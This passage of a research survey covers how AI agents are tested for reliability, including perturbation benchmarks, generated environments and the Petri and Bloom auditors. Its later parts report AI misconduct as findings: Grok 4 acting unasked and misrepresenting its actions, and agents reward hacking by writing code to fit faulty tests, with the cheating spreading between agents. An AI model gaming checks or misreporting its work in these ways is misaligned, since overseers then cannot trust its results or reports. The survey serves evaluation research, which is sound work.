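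The researchers then fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages, using a method that adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters. None of the three mixtures of 6,500 examples improved its average performance. A larger set of about 25,000 examples lowered performance, and the hit rate for named targets on zoomed pages fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. However, 25,000 examples from ordinary public datasets also lowered performance, so the altered pages were probably not the main cause. The researchers suspect the training method, in which the model learns to copy correct answers.

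Two comparisons support that suspicion. GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with additional reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks, and it does much better on targets described by their position relative to a neighbour. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to copy answers lost 58 points to tool errors, while its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning lost 32. Neither study combined perturbed data with both training methods, so the question remains open. Domain randomization may also need more than a small adjustment to a finished model.

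### Changing the customer's language

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study's error rates for tool calls in four languages. These rates show how a perturbation can change which model looks best.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
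| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-5 came fourth out of five in English but first in Chinese. Qwen3-Next-80B came second in English and last in Igbo. Granite did best in English, but a company that chose it for that reason and then opened in Taiwan would get about 42% more errors in Chinese than with GPT-5.

Language is also one of the few perturbations here whose frequency a company can easily measure. If 10% of a company's customers write in Chinese and the rest in English, GPT-5's expected error rate is 15.0% and Granite's is 7.7%, so Granite is still the better choice. If 60% write in Chinese, the expected rates are 22.5% for GPT-5 and 25.9% for Granite, so GPT-5 is the better choice.

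### Repeated runs, rewording and faults

The experiments so far tested each condition with one attempt at a single step. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, reworded requests and faulty tools in tasks with several steps, such as booking a flight or processing a return. A program checked the final state of the database, so an agent could reach the right result by any route.

The measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass^k for that task is *p*ᵏ. For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of these values, which can't be calculated from the overall success rate alone. For example, two agents that each succeed in half of their attempts can have different pass^2 scores. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and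 always fails the rest scores 50%, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 25%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it handles and send the rest to staff, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's tasks to send.

Gupta used *k* = 2 and two levels of rewording beyond the original. The first level replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. The second also adds irrelevant details, paraphrases the request and has the user correct it partway through. Separately, half of the runs had faulty tools, set so that about 17.5% of calls time out, hit a rate limit, or return incomplete, outdated or differently formatted data.

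Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the second level. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each percentage comes from 160 runs, so Gemini's drop means 14 more failures. Those runs cover only 20 tasks, each repeated eight times with different faults and agent designs. If the task largely determines whether the agent fails, the evidence is closer to 20 independent observations than to 160. The drop is probably real, since both models showed it, but its size is uncertain.

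In a separate comparison, Gupta tested one type of fault at a time over 80 runs. Agents failed once with timeouts, twice with incomplete responses and five times with rate limits. Rate limits were also more harmful than timeouts in the tool-call benchmark, although Gupta's five failures against one are weak evidence.

Gupta advises developers to expect a production success rate of 70–80% from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The experiment contains no production data, so the figure is a guess. Gupta acknowledges that the tasks are synthetic and that detecting rare failures may require more than 10,000 runs.

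### Newer models

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 165 general research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in the other 24.

They divide reliability into four parts, which draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous:

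- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it keeps its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

Consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of five attempts that succeeded. A task the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, while one it completes in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. Robustness is accuracy under the perturbation divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

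Most models scored close to the maximum for handling faulty tools and changes to the environment, such as renamed parameters and different date formats. Reworded instructions caused more trouble. Models varied widely in how well they handled them, though the newest ones did modestly better. Consistency stayed low even in the newest models. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. In the airline tasks, recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

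These results seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that tool errors did great damage and paraphrases very little. Newer models could explain the difference, as could the test design, which let agents continue after an error and required only that they finish the task. Gupta's results suggest that the design matters a great deal, because faulty tools did little harm to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model than o4-mini, in a test that allowed retries. Rewording may have done more harm here because the tasks were longer, and a small difference in how the agent reads the request can change the whole conversation.

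Part of the loss from rewording could be an artefact of the measure, because the ratio is capped at 1 and chance can therefore lower it more easily than raise it. But the same cap applies to faults and format changes, where most models scored near 1, so it cannot explain much of the difference. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may sometimes have changed the meaning, which is harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in their own benchmark by having a model compare about 50 original and altered texts of each kind. The model found no changes of intent, but it found a request in which typing errors had misspelt the names of a patient and a doctor. An agent that booked the appointment under the misspelt name would have followed the request as written.

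Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability. The first is that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but argue that current models are far from that point and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The second is that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. They reply that developers can omit or reweight any measure that does not suit the application.

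They also warn that their perturbations cover only some of the changes that agents face in use, so the high scores cannot rule out serious weaknesses, especially with so few tasks. If the task determines whether an agent fails, 26 airline tasks without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

### From bug reports to tests

A benchmark based on bug reports measures failures that somebody has already seen, and it may not reproduce even those. In the tool-call benchmark, the bug reports often describe something quite different from the tests based on them.

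| What the bug report describes | What the test does |
|---|---|
| A default setting had no time limit, so the agent waited forever | Returns a message saying that the tool timed out |
| Two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software connecting them to the agent froze | Asks the model to choose between two tools with the same name |
| A user's misspelling ended up in the name of a tool, and the program crashed | Adds typing errors, with an instruction to leave names and technical terms alone |
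| A model's output was malformed, and the software silently dropped the tool call | Returns a message saying that the response could not be parsed |

In the first two cases, the fault was in the software around the model, so even a perfect model would have been stuck. An agent can still have all four bugs even if the model it is built on passes all four tests. Catching them would require running the complete agent, including its connecting software, against a service that actually hangs.

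Zhou and colleagues reread every report they used as a source, replaced two that concerned something else, and state that four of the 22 perturbations have no exactly matching report. They also list eight kinds of failure that appear in bug reports but that the benchmark does not yet cover. One is a tool that reports success without having done anything, which could lead a refund agent to tell a customer that the money is on its way when it is not. Another is a tool that returns outdated information.

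They put a tool error at the first call of every task so that every model would face it at the same point, which makes comparisons between models fairer. Because every task includes an error, the 30-point loss describes what happens after an error, not a drop in overall performance. If one conversation in 200 involves a tool error, a 30-point loss in those conversations lowers the overall success rate by only 0.15 points. They acknowledge that longer conversations could change the result in either direction, because an agent has more chances to recover but also more time for mistakes to accumulate.

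The experiments also differ in how relevant they are to the strongest current models.

| Experiment | Most capable or newest models tested | Task | How often the condition occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, o4-mini | One tool call, plus a second turn after an error | Every altered task |
| *GUI-Perturbed* | Three models with 7 billion parameters | One click | Every altered task |
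| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Tool calls | Every request in the language |
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Several steps | About 17.5% of tool calls, for faults |
| Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several steps | Probability of 20%, for faults |

Only the last experiment includes models released in 2026 that were among the best available at the time, and it does not include the newer GPT-6 Astra. The large losses in the first two rows are therefore poor predictions for an agent built on a current model, though they may still be useful to companies that use small models to save money.

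None of these experiments checked whether the conditions that made agents fail in the test also made the same agents fail in production. Robotics researchers made that comparison by repeating each kind of change on real robots. A software company could make a similar comparison by grouping its production conversations by language, tool error and page version, then comparing each group's failure rate with the drop in performance that the same condition caused in the test.

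## Generated environments and adversarial search for software agents

Perturbations alter existing tasks. Some researchers instead use programs and language models to write new tasks, along with the software in which the agent carries them out. Such an environment has five parts. The back end is a small program with a database that keeps track of orders, emails or whatever else the agent handles. Starting data fills the database, and tools let the agent read and change it. An instruction tells the agent what to do, and a checker scores the result. The parts have to be consistent. If the instruction mentions an order that the starting data lacks, no agent can do the task.

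### From a request to a scored run

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-English request into a working environment for testing OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, which use email and other services through tool calls. Language models handle most of the process, acting as parser, generator and validator.

Suppose a company asks for a task in which a customer has bought the same lamp twice, and only one purchase is still within the 30-day return window. The system would handle this invented request roughly as follows:

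1. The parser splits the request into actions (look up the orders, issue a refund), objects (a customer, two orders) and constraints (no refunds after 30 days).
2. The generator writes the environment. The database holds order 101, delivered 20 days ago, and order 102, delivered 59 days ago. The tools are `get_orders`, `get_policy` and `issue_refund`. The customer writes that the newer lamp is broken and asks for a refund.
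3. The generator also writes the checker. Refunding order 101 earns 50% of the completion mark, reading the policy earns 20%, and a clear reply, as judged by a language model, earns 30%. Any refund on order 102 sets the whole score to zero.
4. The validator checks the format (for example, that the weights add up to one) and the coverage (every action, object and constraint appears in the environment). It then asks a language model, in a single call, whether the task is feasible. If a check fails, the system tries again up to three times before it discards the task.
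5. The agent runs in a sealed container, where a quarter of its tool calls return an error at random. The server logs every call, so the agent gets no credit for a refund that it only claims to have made.

The score is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent did something forbidden and 1 otherwise. Robustness is the share of injected errors that the agent recovered from. An agent that refunds order 101 and replies clearly, but never reads the policy, has a completion mark of 0.8. If it also recovers from every error, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84.

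Suppose the agent reads the policy but refunds order 101 twice. This checker tests only whether order 101 was refunded, so the agent gets full marks. The validator would not flag this, because it compares the environment with the request, and the request did not mention double payments. Random errors would not reveal the problem unless the back end issued the refund before returning the error.

Li, Li and colleagues tested eight models this way, and all of them recovered from every injected error. The robustness term therefore added 20 points to every run that passed the safety check and didn't help distinguish the models. The software running the model had more effect on scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged from 53.2 to 69.0 depending on the program that ran it. That range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the eight models (58.8 and 43.6), which is a good reason to test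 the complete agent.

### Starting from the tool calls

*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, a program that first picks a sequence of tool calls and then has a language model write an instruction to match, so every task starts out with a known solution.

RandomWorld has 73 basic types of data, such as a month name, a price or a film title. Each type comes with code that produces random examples and code that recognises valid ones. To make a tool, the program picks input and output types and asks GPT-4o to invent a name and description for a tool that would connect them. GPT-4o also rates how plausible the tool is from 1 to 5, and the program discards anything below 4. It kept about 11% of candidates.

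The program then chains tools whose types are compatible, removes calls that do not contribute to the final answer, and adds new ones until the chain reaches the intended length. In one of the paper's examples, the chain looks up two items in an Amazon cart, finds the lowest available price for each and adds the prices. GPT-4o turns this into a question about what the two items would cost together. It receives placeholders instead of the tools' outputs, so the question can't reveal the answer.

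RandomWorld's tools have no shared database. A price tool, for example, returns a random number between 1 and 5,000 and stores it, so the same query gets the same answer later in the run. This works for lookups, but a refund tool built this way would leave the customer's balance unchanged, and a second refund would look just like the first. RandomWorld is therefore better suited to training agents to chain tools, which is its purpose, than to testing for double payments.

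Other generators work from explicit parameters. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, generate research tasks from a short configuration file. The file sets the field, the parts of an algorithm that the agent may rewrite, the datasets it can use during development, the datasets for the final evaluation, and a few other options. The program creates the evaluation half only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot look at it early. For a field with *m* rewritable parts, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the underlying code, the number of possible tasks is

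6*b* × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The 6 is the product of three possible goals (accuracy, energy use or speed) and two starting points. The last bracket is the number of ways to assign the datasets to development, evaluation or neither, with at least one in development and one in evaluation. Six parts, four datasets and two versions of the code give 37,800 tasks, and a fifth dataset raises the number to 136,080. All 98,280 extra tasks come from adding one dataset, so the number of tasks a generator can produce is a poor measure of their variety.

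### Changing the tools between versions

Companies also change their software after an agent goes into use. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generate such changes with a system called ProEvolve. It represents an environment as a graph in which each node is a piece of information, such as a customer's ID or an order number, and each arrow is a relation or a tool that leads from one piece to another. A language model proposes one of three kinds of edit:

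- Completion adds a capability, such as paying in instalments, with the data and tools it requires.
- Saturation adds a shortcut, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything they have bought.
- Deprecation removes tools or data.

The system rewrites the database and tools to match the edited graph, tests the new code, and draws tasks from connected parts of the graph. Because each task comes from the current version of the graph, it should require only things that the agent can still reach.

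Li, Xie and colleagues applied the three edits, in that order, to a simulated online shop 50 times. The table shows the share of steps each model completed successfully.

| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcut added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
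| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

All five models did worse after the last edit. GPT-5's score fell by 32 points. Its tool calls rose from 14.9 to 20.6 per task, which the researchers attribute to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked.

The description of these comparisons as measuring the effect of a single controlled change is too strong, because each version has its own tasks. Some of the drop after the last edit could come from harder tasks, and some of the rise after the earlier edits could come from easier ones. Running the same tasks before and after an edit, excluding any that had become impossible, would separate the effect of the edit from that of task difficulty.

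Another experiment gave the agents a record of their work in an earlier version of the shop. Most made fewer tool calls with this record but completed no more of the task, and some completed less. A refund agent that keeps notes could fail this way when a supplier renames a tool, and a test environment that never changes would not reveal the failure.

### How often generated tasks are faulty

ProEvolve's code had the most thorough checks. For the online shop, 90.8% of the automatic tests passed. The researchers traced 51% of the failures to mistakes in the tests and 23% to unusual cases with little practical effect. Only 10%, or about 1% of all tests, affected what a tool did. By this measure, 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the versions of a smaller airline environment had no faulty tools. The system discards faulty versions before making the next edit.

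Working code does not guarantee a sensible task. Li, Xie and colleagues had a language model rate 200 tasks from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the averages ranged from 4.50 to 5.00. Every task scored 5 for suitable difficulty, so the ratings probably do not distinguish well between good and poor tasks.

RandomWorld discarded any task that GPT-4o could not solve from the instruction alone. About 60% of the candidate environments remained after this check and the removal of duplicates. GPT-4o had only the necessary tools, listed in the right order, so many of its failures were probably due to incomplete instructions. But the check also discards clearly worded tasks that are too hard for GPT-4o. This does little harm in training, but in a test it removes some of the tasks most likely to make an agent fail.

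Li, Li and colleagues compared ClawEnvKit with human work by generating 104 environments to match the 104 tasks of Claw-Eval, a hand-written benchmark, using the same kinds of service.

| Measure | Hand-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 100% |
| Coherence | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Clarity | 3.38 | 3.52 |

The first row means little for the generated set, because the validator had already removed tasks that failed its checks. A language model scored coherence, or how well the instruction, tools and checker fit together. It could see the generated checkers but not the hand-written ones, which were embedded in code. Li, Li and colleagues attribute the difference in coherence scores to this, so the comparison does not show that the generated tasks fit together better. It does suggest that their instructions are about as clear as human-written ones, at a small fraction of the cost.

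The hand-written standard may not be very high either, given the errors in nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks.

None of these figures gives the share of faulty tasks among those that pass every check, which is the number a tester most needs. Suppose that 10% of generated tasks are faulty and the validator catches four-fifths of them. About 2.2% of the accepted tasks are then faulty, or 23 in a set of 1,040. If the agent fails all 23 and makes real mistakes on five other tasks, an engineer has to look through 28 failures to find the five real mistakes. A person could estimate the faulty share by attempting a random sample of accepted tasks. If all 100 tasks in a sample were sound, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on that share at 3%.

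A set of about 100 tasks can also be too small to rank agents. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, MiniMax M2.7 scored higher than the older M2.5 on a set of 1,040 environments, 49.4 to 43.6, but lower on their set of 104, 44.9 to 51.4. These results contradict their statement that scores on the two sets differ by less than 2% for every model and program.

According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, methods for checking that an environment is correct are well established, but much less research covers how to measure its diversity, complexity and realism.

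### Whether realism matters

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that the realism of a training environment did not explain how well an agent did in other environments. They used four text environments: an online shop, household chores, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three.

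The household environment was the worst to train on. Training on chores harmed the model's laboratory work more than training on the puzzle did, even though the laboratory tasks resemble household chores.

| Training | Success in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 18.0% |
| Household chores | 10.0% |
| Sokoban | 13.0% |
| Online shop | 13.8% |

All three kinds of training made the model worse at laboratory tasks, so the study mostly measures how much ability a model keeps. Liu, Guan and colleagues relate the differences to the amount of text in each observation and the number of steps a task takes. To test the effect of the amount of text, they added irrelevant details to half of the training runs, such as a monitor in the kitchen that displays a shopping page. For the starting model in the table, this raised success in the other environments by 6% to 33%, depending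 on where the model had trained. They studied four environments and one small model, and they call their evidence indicative.

The finding does not establish how realistic a test has to be, because the study did not test whether failures in one environment predict failures in another. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, may teach a model to plan ahead, but a company can't use a Sokoban score to predict whether its agent will pay twice after a timeout. To find that fault, the test needs a payment service that behaves like the real one when it times out, but the product names can be arbitrary. However, a tester looking for unknown failures does not know which details they depend on.

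Varying irrelevant text in a test could still be useful. If a long email signature makes the agent refund the wrong lamp, the company can check how often its customers' emails have long signatures.

### Environments and agents that compete

The generators described so far pay no attention to where a particular agent fails. Sygkounas and colleagues add a search. In their system, COvolve, GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the agents as Python programs, and each side tries to beat the other. One round goes as follows:

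1. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the current agent program for the latest environment. The system keeps the most successful.
2. The system runs every saved agent in every saved environment, 100 times each, and records the success rates in a table.
3. From this table, it calculates the mixture of agents with the highest success rate in its worst environment.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the latest environment. The system keeps the one where the mixture does worst.

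Suppose there are two agents and two mazes. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time in the first maze and 30% in the second, while agent B succeeds 40% and 80% of the time. A's worst result is 30% and B's is 40%. Choosing A in 40% of attempts and B in the rest gives a success rate of 60% in both mazes, the highest worst-case rate that any mixture of the two can reach. To lower that rate, GPT-5.2 has to write a maze in which the mixture as a whole succeeds less than 60% of the time. Keeping the old mazes in the table stops the agents from improving on new mazes at the expense of earlier ones.

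A tester with a finished agent would need only the fourth step. Rewriting an environment's code gives the search more freedom than adjusting a list of parameters. For the refund desk, the model might add a second payment service, even if nobody had made the number of services adjustable. It might also write a payment service that never works, which is the usual risk of searching for low scores. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest that later versions could use regret instead of low scores.

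Their experiments tested agents that were fixed programs, in mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving, so they provide little evidence about how well this kind of search would work on an agent that runs on a language model.

### How an automated auditor works

Anthropic's Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a language model to search for bad behaviour through conversation. One model, the auditor, plays everyone and everything that the model under test (the target) deals with. Another model, the judge, scores the result. The search starts from a seed, a few sentences that describe the situation to create. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a seed that tells the auditor to play someone at the start of a manic episode who wants support for a destructive plan. The audit then runs like this:

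1. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's standing instructions, invents any tools it needs, and sends the first message. In the example, the user wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada.
2. The target replies or calls a tool. No tool really runs, so the auditor makes up the result.
3. The auditor either continues the conversation or rolls it back to an earlier point and tries something else. The target forgets the abandoned branch, but the auditor remembers it.
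4. The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
5. The judge reads the whole transcript, including the branches, and scores each behaviour on a list from 1 to 10, citing the messages that support each score.

If the target refuses to help with the Nevada plan, the auditor might go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, leaving out the savings. With a refund agent, the auditor could repeat the same false claim while posing as an angry customer, then a lawyer, then a colleague from another department.

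The judge also scores the audit itself. It flags implausible scenarios, conversations that repeat without progressing, and auditors that failed to carry out the plan. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores before trusting the other results.

Invented tools are the main weakness in testing an agent that handles money. If the auditor reports an order as delivered and later as still on its way, a wrong refund could result from that contradiction rather than from a flaw in the agent. An extension, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs coding agents such as Claude Code with the instructions and tool definitions they have in real use, but the auditor still invents most tool results. Petri Dish could therefore reveal a failure caused by an agent's standing instructions, but not one in which a real service hangs and the agent waits forever.

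### What auditors have found

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds, which cover topics such as collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, which gave 362 conversations per target, and three judge models scored every conversation.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Earlier models were much more likely to help with dangerous requests or lie about what they had done. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had requested. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would act without instructions and then misrepresent what it had done when the user asked. A checker that only compares the final state of a database with the correct one would miss the misrepresentation.

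All these models now have successors, so the results are more useful as evidence of what an auditor can detect than as a guide to current models. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, had taken over Petri's development.

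Anthropic points out that an average score depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary, so the scores are not failure rates. The second version of Petri added 70 seeds to the existing 111. If none of the new seeds gave a model any reason to deceive, its average score for deception would fall by 39% even though the model had not changed. Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more reliable.

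Details within a seed also matter. To make the scenarios more realistic, Anthropic placed opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounded them with routine material. Several models then took less drastic action on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, the researchers thought some models had probably missed or ignored the opportunity. A lower score can therefore mean that the test has become harder to fail, in which case the company learns nothing about what the agent does when it notices an opportunity.

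### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Petri is used to explore a model's behaviour, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool from Anthropic, measures one behaviour at a time. Given a description of the behaviour, a language model works out what it would look like and writes scenarios that might elicit it. A model then plays the user and the tools in each scenario, without rolling back the conversation, and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

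Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, so the researchers tested Bloom on behaviours they had planted. They instructed a model to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or growing more and more enthusiastic, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. The experiment is a fair test of whether Bloom can detect a habit, but it provides little evidence about whether Bloom can detect a mistake that occurs once in 20,000 conversations, because a model instructed to flatter people will presumably do so much more often than that.

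The judge's scores were also reasonably accurate. On 40 hand-scored conversations, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' scores, although the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1 and one other model.

The results depend a good deal on which models write and run the scenarios. The researchers had four models run the same scenarios on the instructed model and the ordinary one. For growing enthusiasm, the two differed by about 6 points out of 10 when most of the models ran the conversation, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. A team that used GPT-5 as its auditor could have concluded that the behaviour was hardly there. However, the researchers' informal impression was that GPT-5 was better than Opus 4.1 at simulating complicated technical environments.

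The model that writes the test questions also affects their content. When several models wrote questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions that leaned towards the Democrats than any of the others.

Changing the test settings can change even how models rank. The researchers measured how far four Claude models favoured themselves when judging, and compared the rankings from different settings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. *W* was 0.66 when they changed the number of example conversations, 0.63 when they changed the length, and 0.38 when they changed how much the auditor reasoned before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under almost every setting, so a large difference between models persisted, but the order of the other three changed.

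Repeating a scenario reduces one source of error, the variation between runs. In an experiment with 50 scenarios and five runs of each, some scenarios nearly always brought out the behaviour, some almost never did, and the rest varied from run to run. If a refund agent gives in to a false claim in a single conversation, that scenario may produce the failure nearly always or only some of the time. If the conversation was found after a long search, the scenario may even be one that almost never produces it.

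Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether an agent really completed a task, because the judge may be unable to tell. A refund test could combine this section's two approaches. The auditor would play the customer, a role that scripted tests handle badly, while a working copy of the order system would answer the tool calls and a checker would read that system's log.

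### What a search gives up

Suppose a refund agent gives in to a particular false claim in 5% of conversations. An auditor that can roll back and try 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it give in at least once. To find out how often the failure will happen, the company needs to know both how often the agent gives in, which it can measure by repeating the claim many times without rolling back, and how often customers make the claim, which it can look up in its records. If one customer in 1,000 makes the claim, the agent will make about 50 wrong refunds in a million conversations. Bloom's elicitation rate supplies at most the first rate. A model designs Bloom's conversations to bring out the behaviour, and the auditor can keep pushing until it succeeds or runs out of turns.

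A search should find failures in fewer runs than random generation. The large reductions that Uesato and colleagues measured were for agents whose starting conditions are numbers, so they may not carry over to conversations. A fair comparison on a software agent would give the auditor and a random generator the same agent, the same checker and the same budget, including the cost of running the auditor. It would count distinct failures that recur when the tester reruns the test, since an auditor can easily produce 30 versions of one false claim. Judging by the experiment on enthusiasm, the result would also depend on which model did the auditing.

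Both methods are still limited by the models that write and approve the environments. RandomWorld discarded nearly nine-tenths of its tools because GPT-4o rated them implausible, and ClawEnvKit uses a model to check whether each task makes sense. But real software sometimes behaves in ways that don't make sense. Zhou and colleagues found bug reports about tools that report success without having done anything, and a validator might well reject an environment with such a tool as a generator error. Using several models as writers would help if their blind spots differ. Anthropic also advises people who write seeds to draw on real incidents, which adds conditions that models might not generate, but only ones that have already caused trouble.

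## Experiments that vary the number of agents and the length of the task

A tester can also treat scale as an environment parameter. For the refund desk, that means changing how many agents work at once, how many claims each one handles in a session, or how many tools each agent can choose from. Researchers who study groups of agents have mostly varied what the agents can see of each other's work and who is responsible for what. Few have varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same.

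### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

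Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
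|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat in view probably comes from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record that were not given the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Part of the apparent effect of teamwork can therefore be produced by giving that sentence to a single agent.

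Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. A reviewer model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better when the cheat had not already been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it had been accepted.

The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. About four-fifths of the agents in the study ran on Luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behavior.

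Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

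That last comparison is not randomised, because Vaid controlled only the first cheater. The planted cheater also had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 live agents in its network, so it cannot account for most of the initial 11%. Seeing honest code fail may have been enough to make the others cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

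Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents also find cheats on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which one agent found a way to fool the proof checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

### What a test with one agent can and can't find

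An ordinary test of one agent would miss this failure, because the agent never sees a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. But a tester may not need a whole team to find it. In many of Vaid's experiments, a single live agent read a record prepared in advance. A tester could similarly show a refund agent a case log in which a colleague skipped the eligibility check and the system approved the refund. The planted work has to be convincing. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

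Other failures do require a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources that could complete eight jobs. Each prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents within a group in one condition and different for each in the other. Across all groups, both conditions used the same set of prompts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs when the numbers matched and 7.3 when they differed, although the agents requested the most popular option almost equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). Agents with identical prompts presumably made the same choice and interfered with each other. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed the difference, because their individual choices were nearly the same on average in both conditions.

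### Nobody checks the whole system

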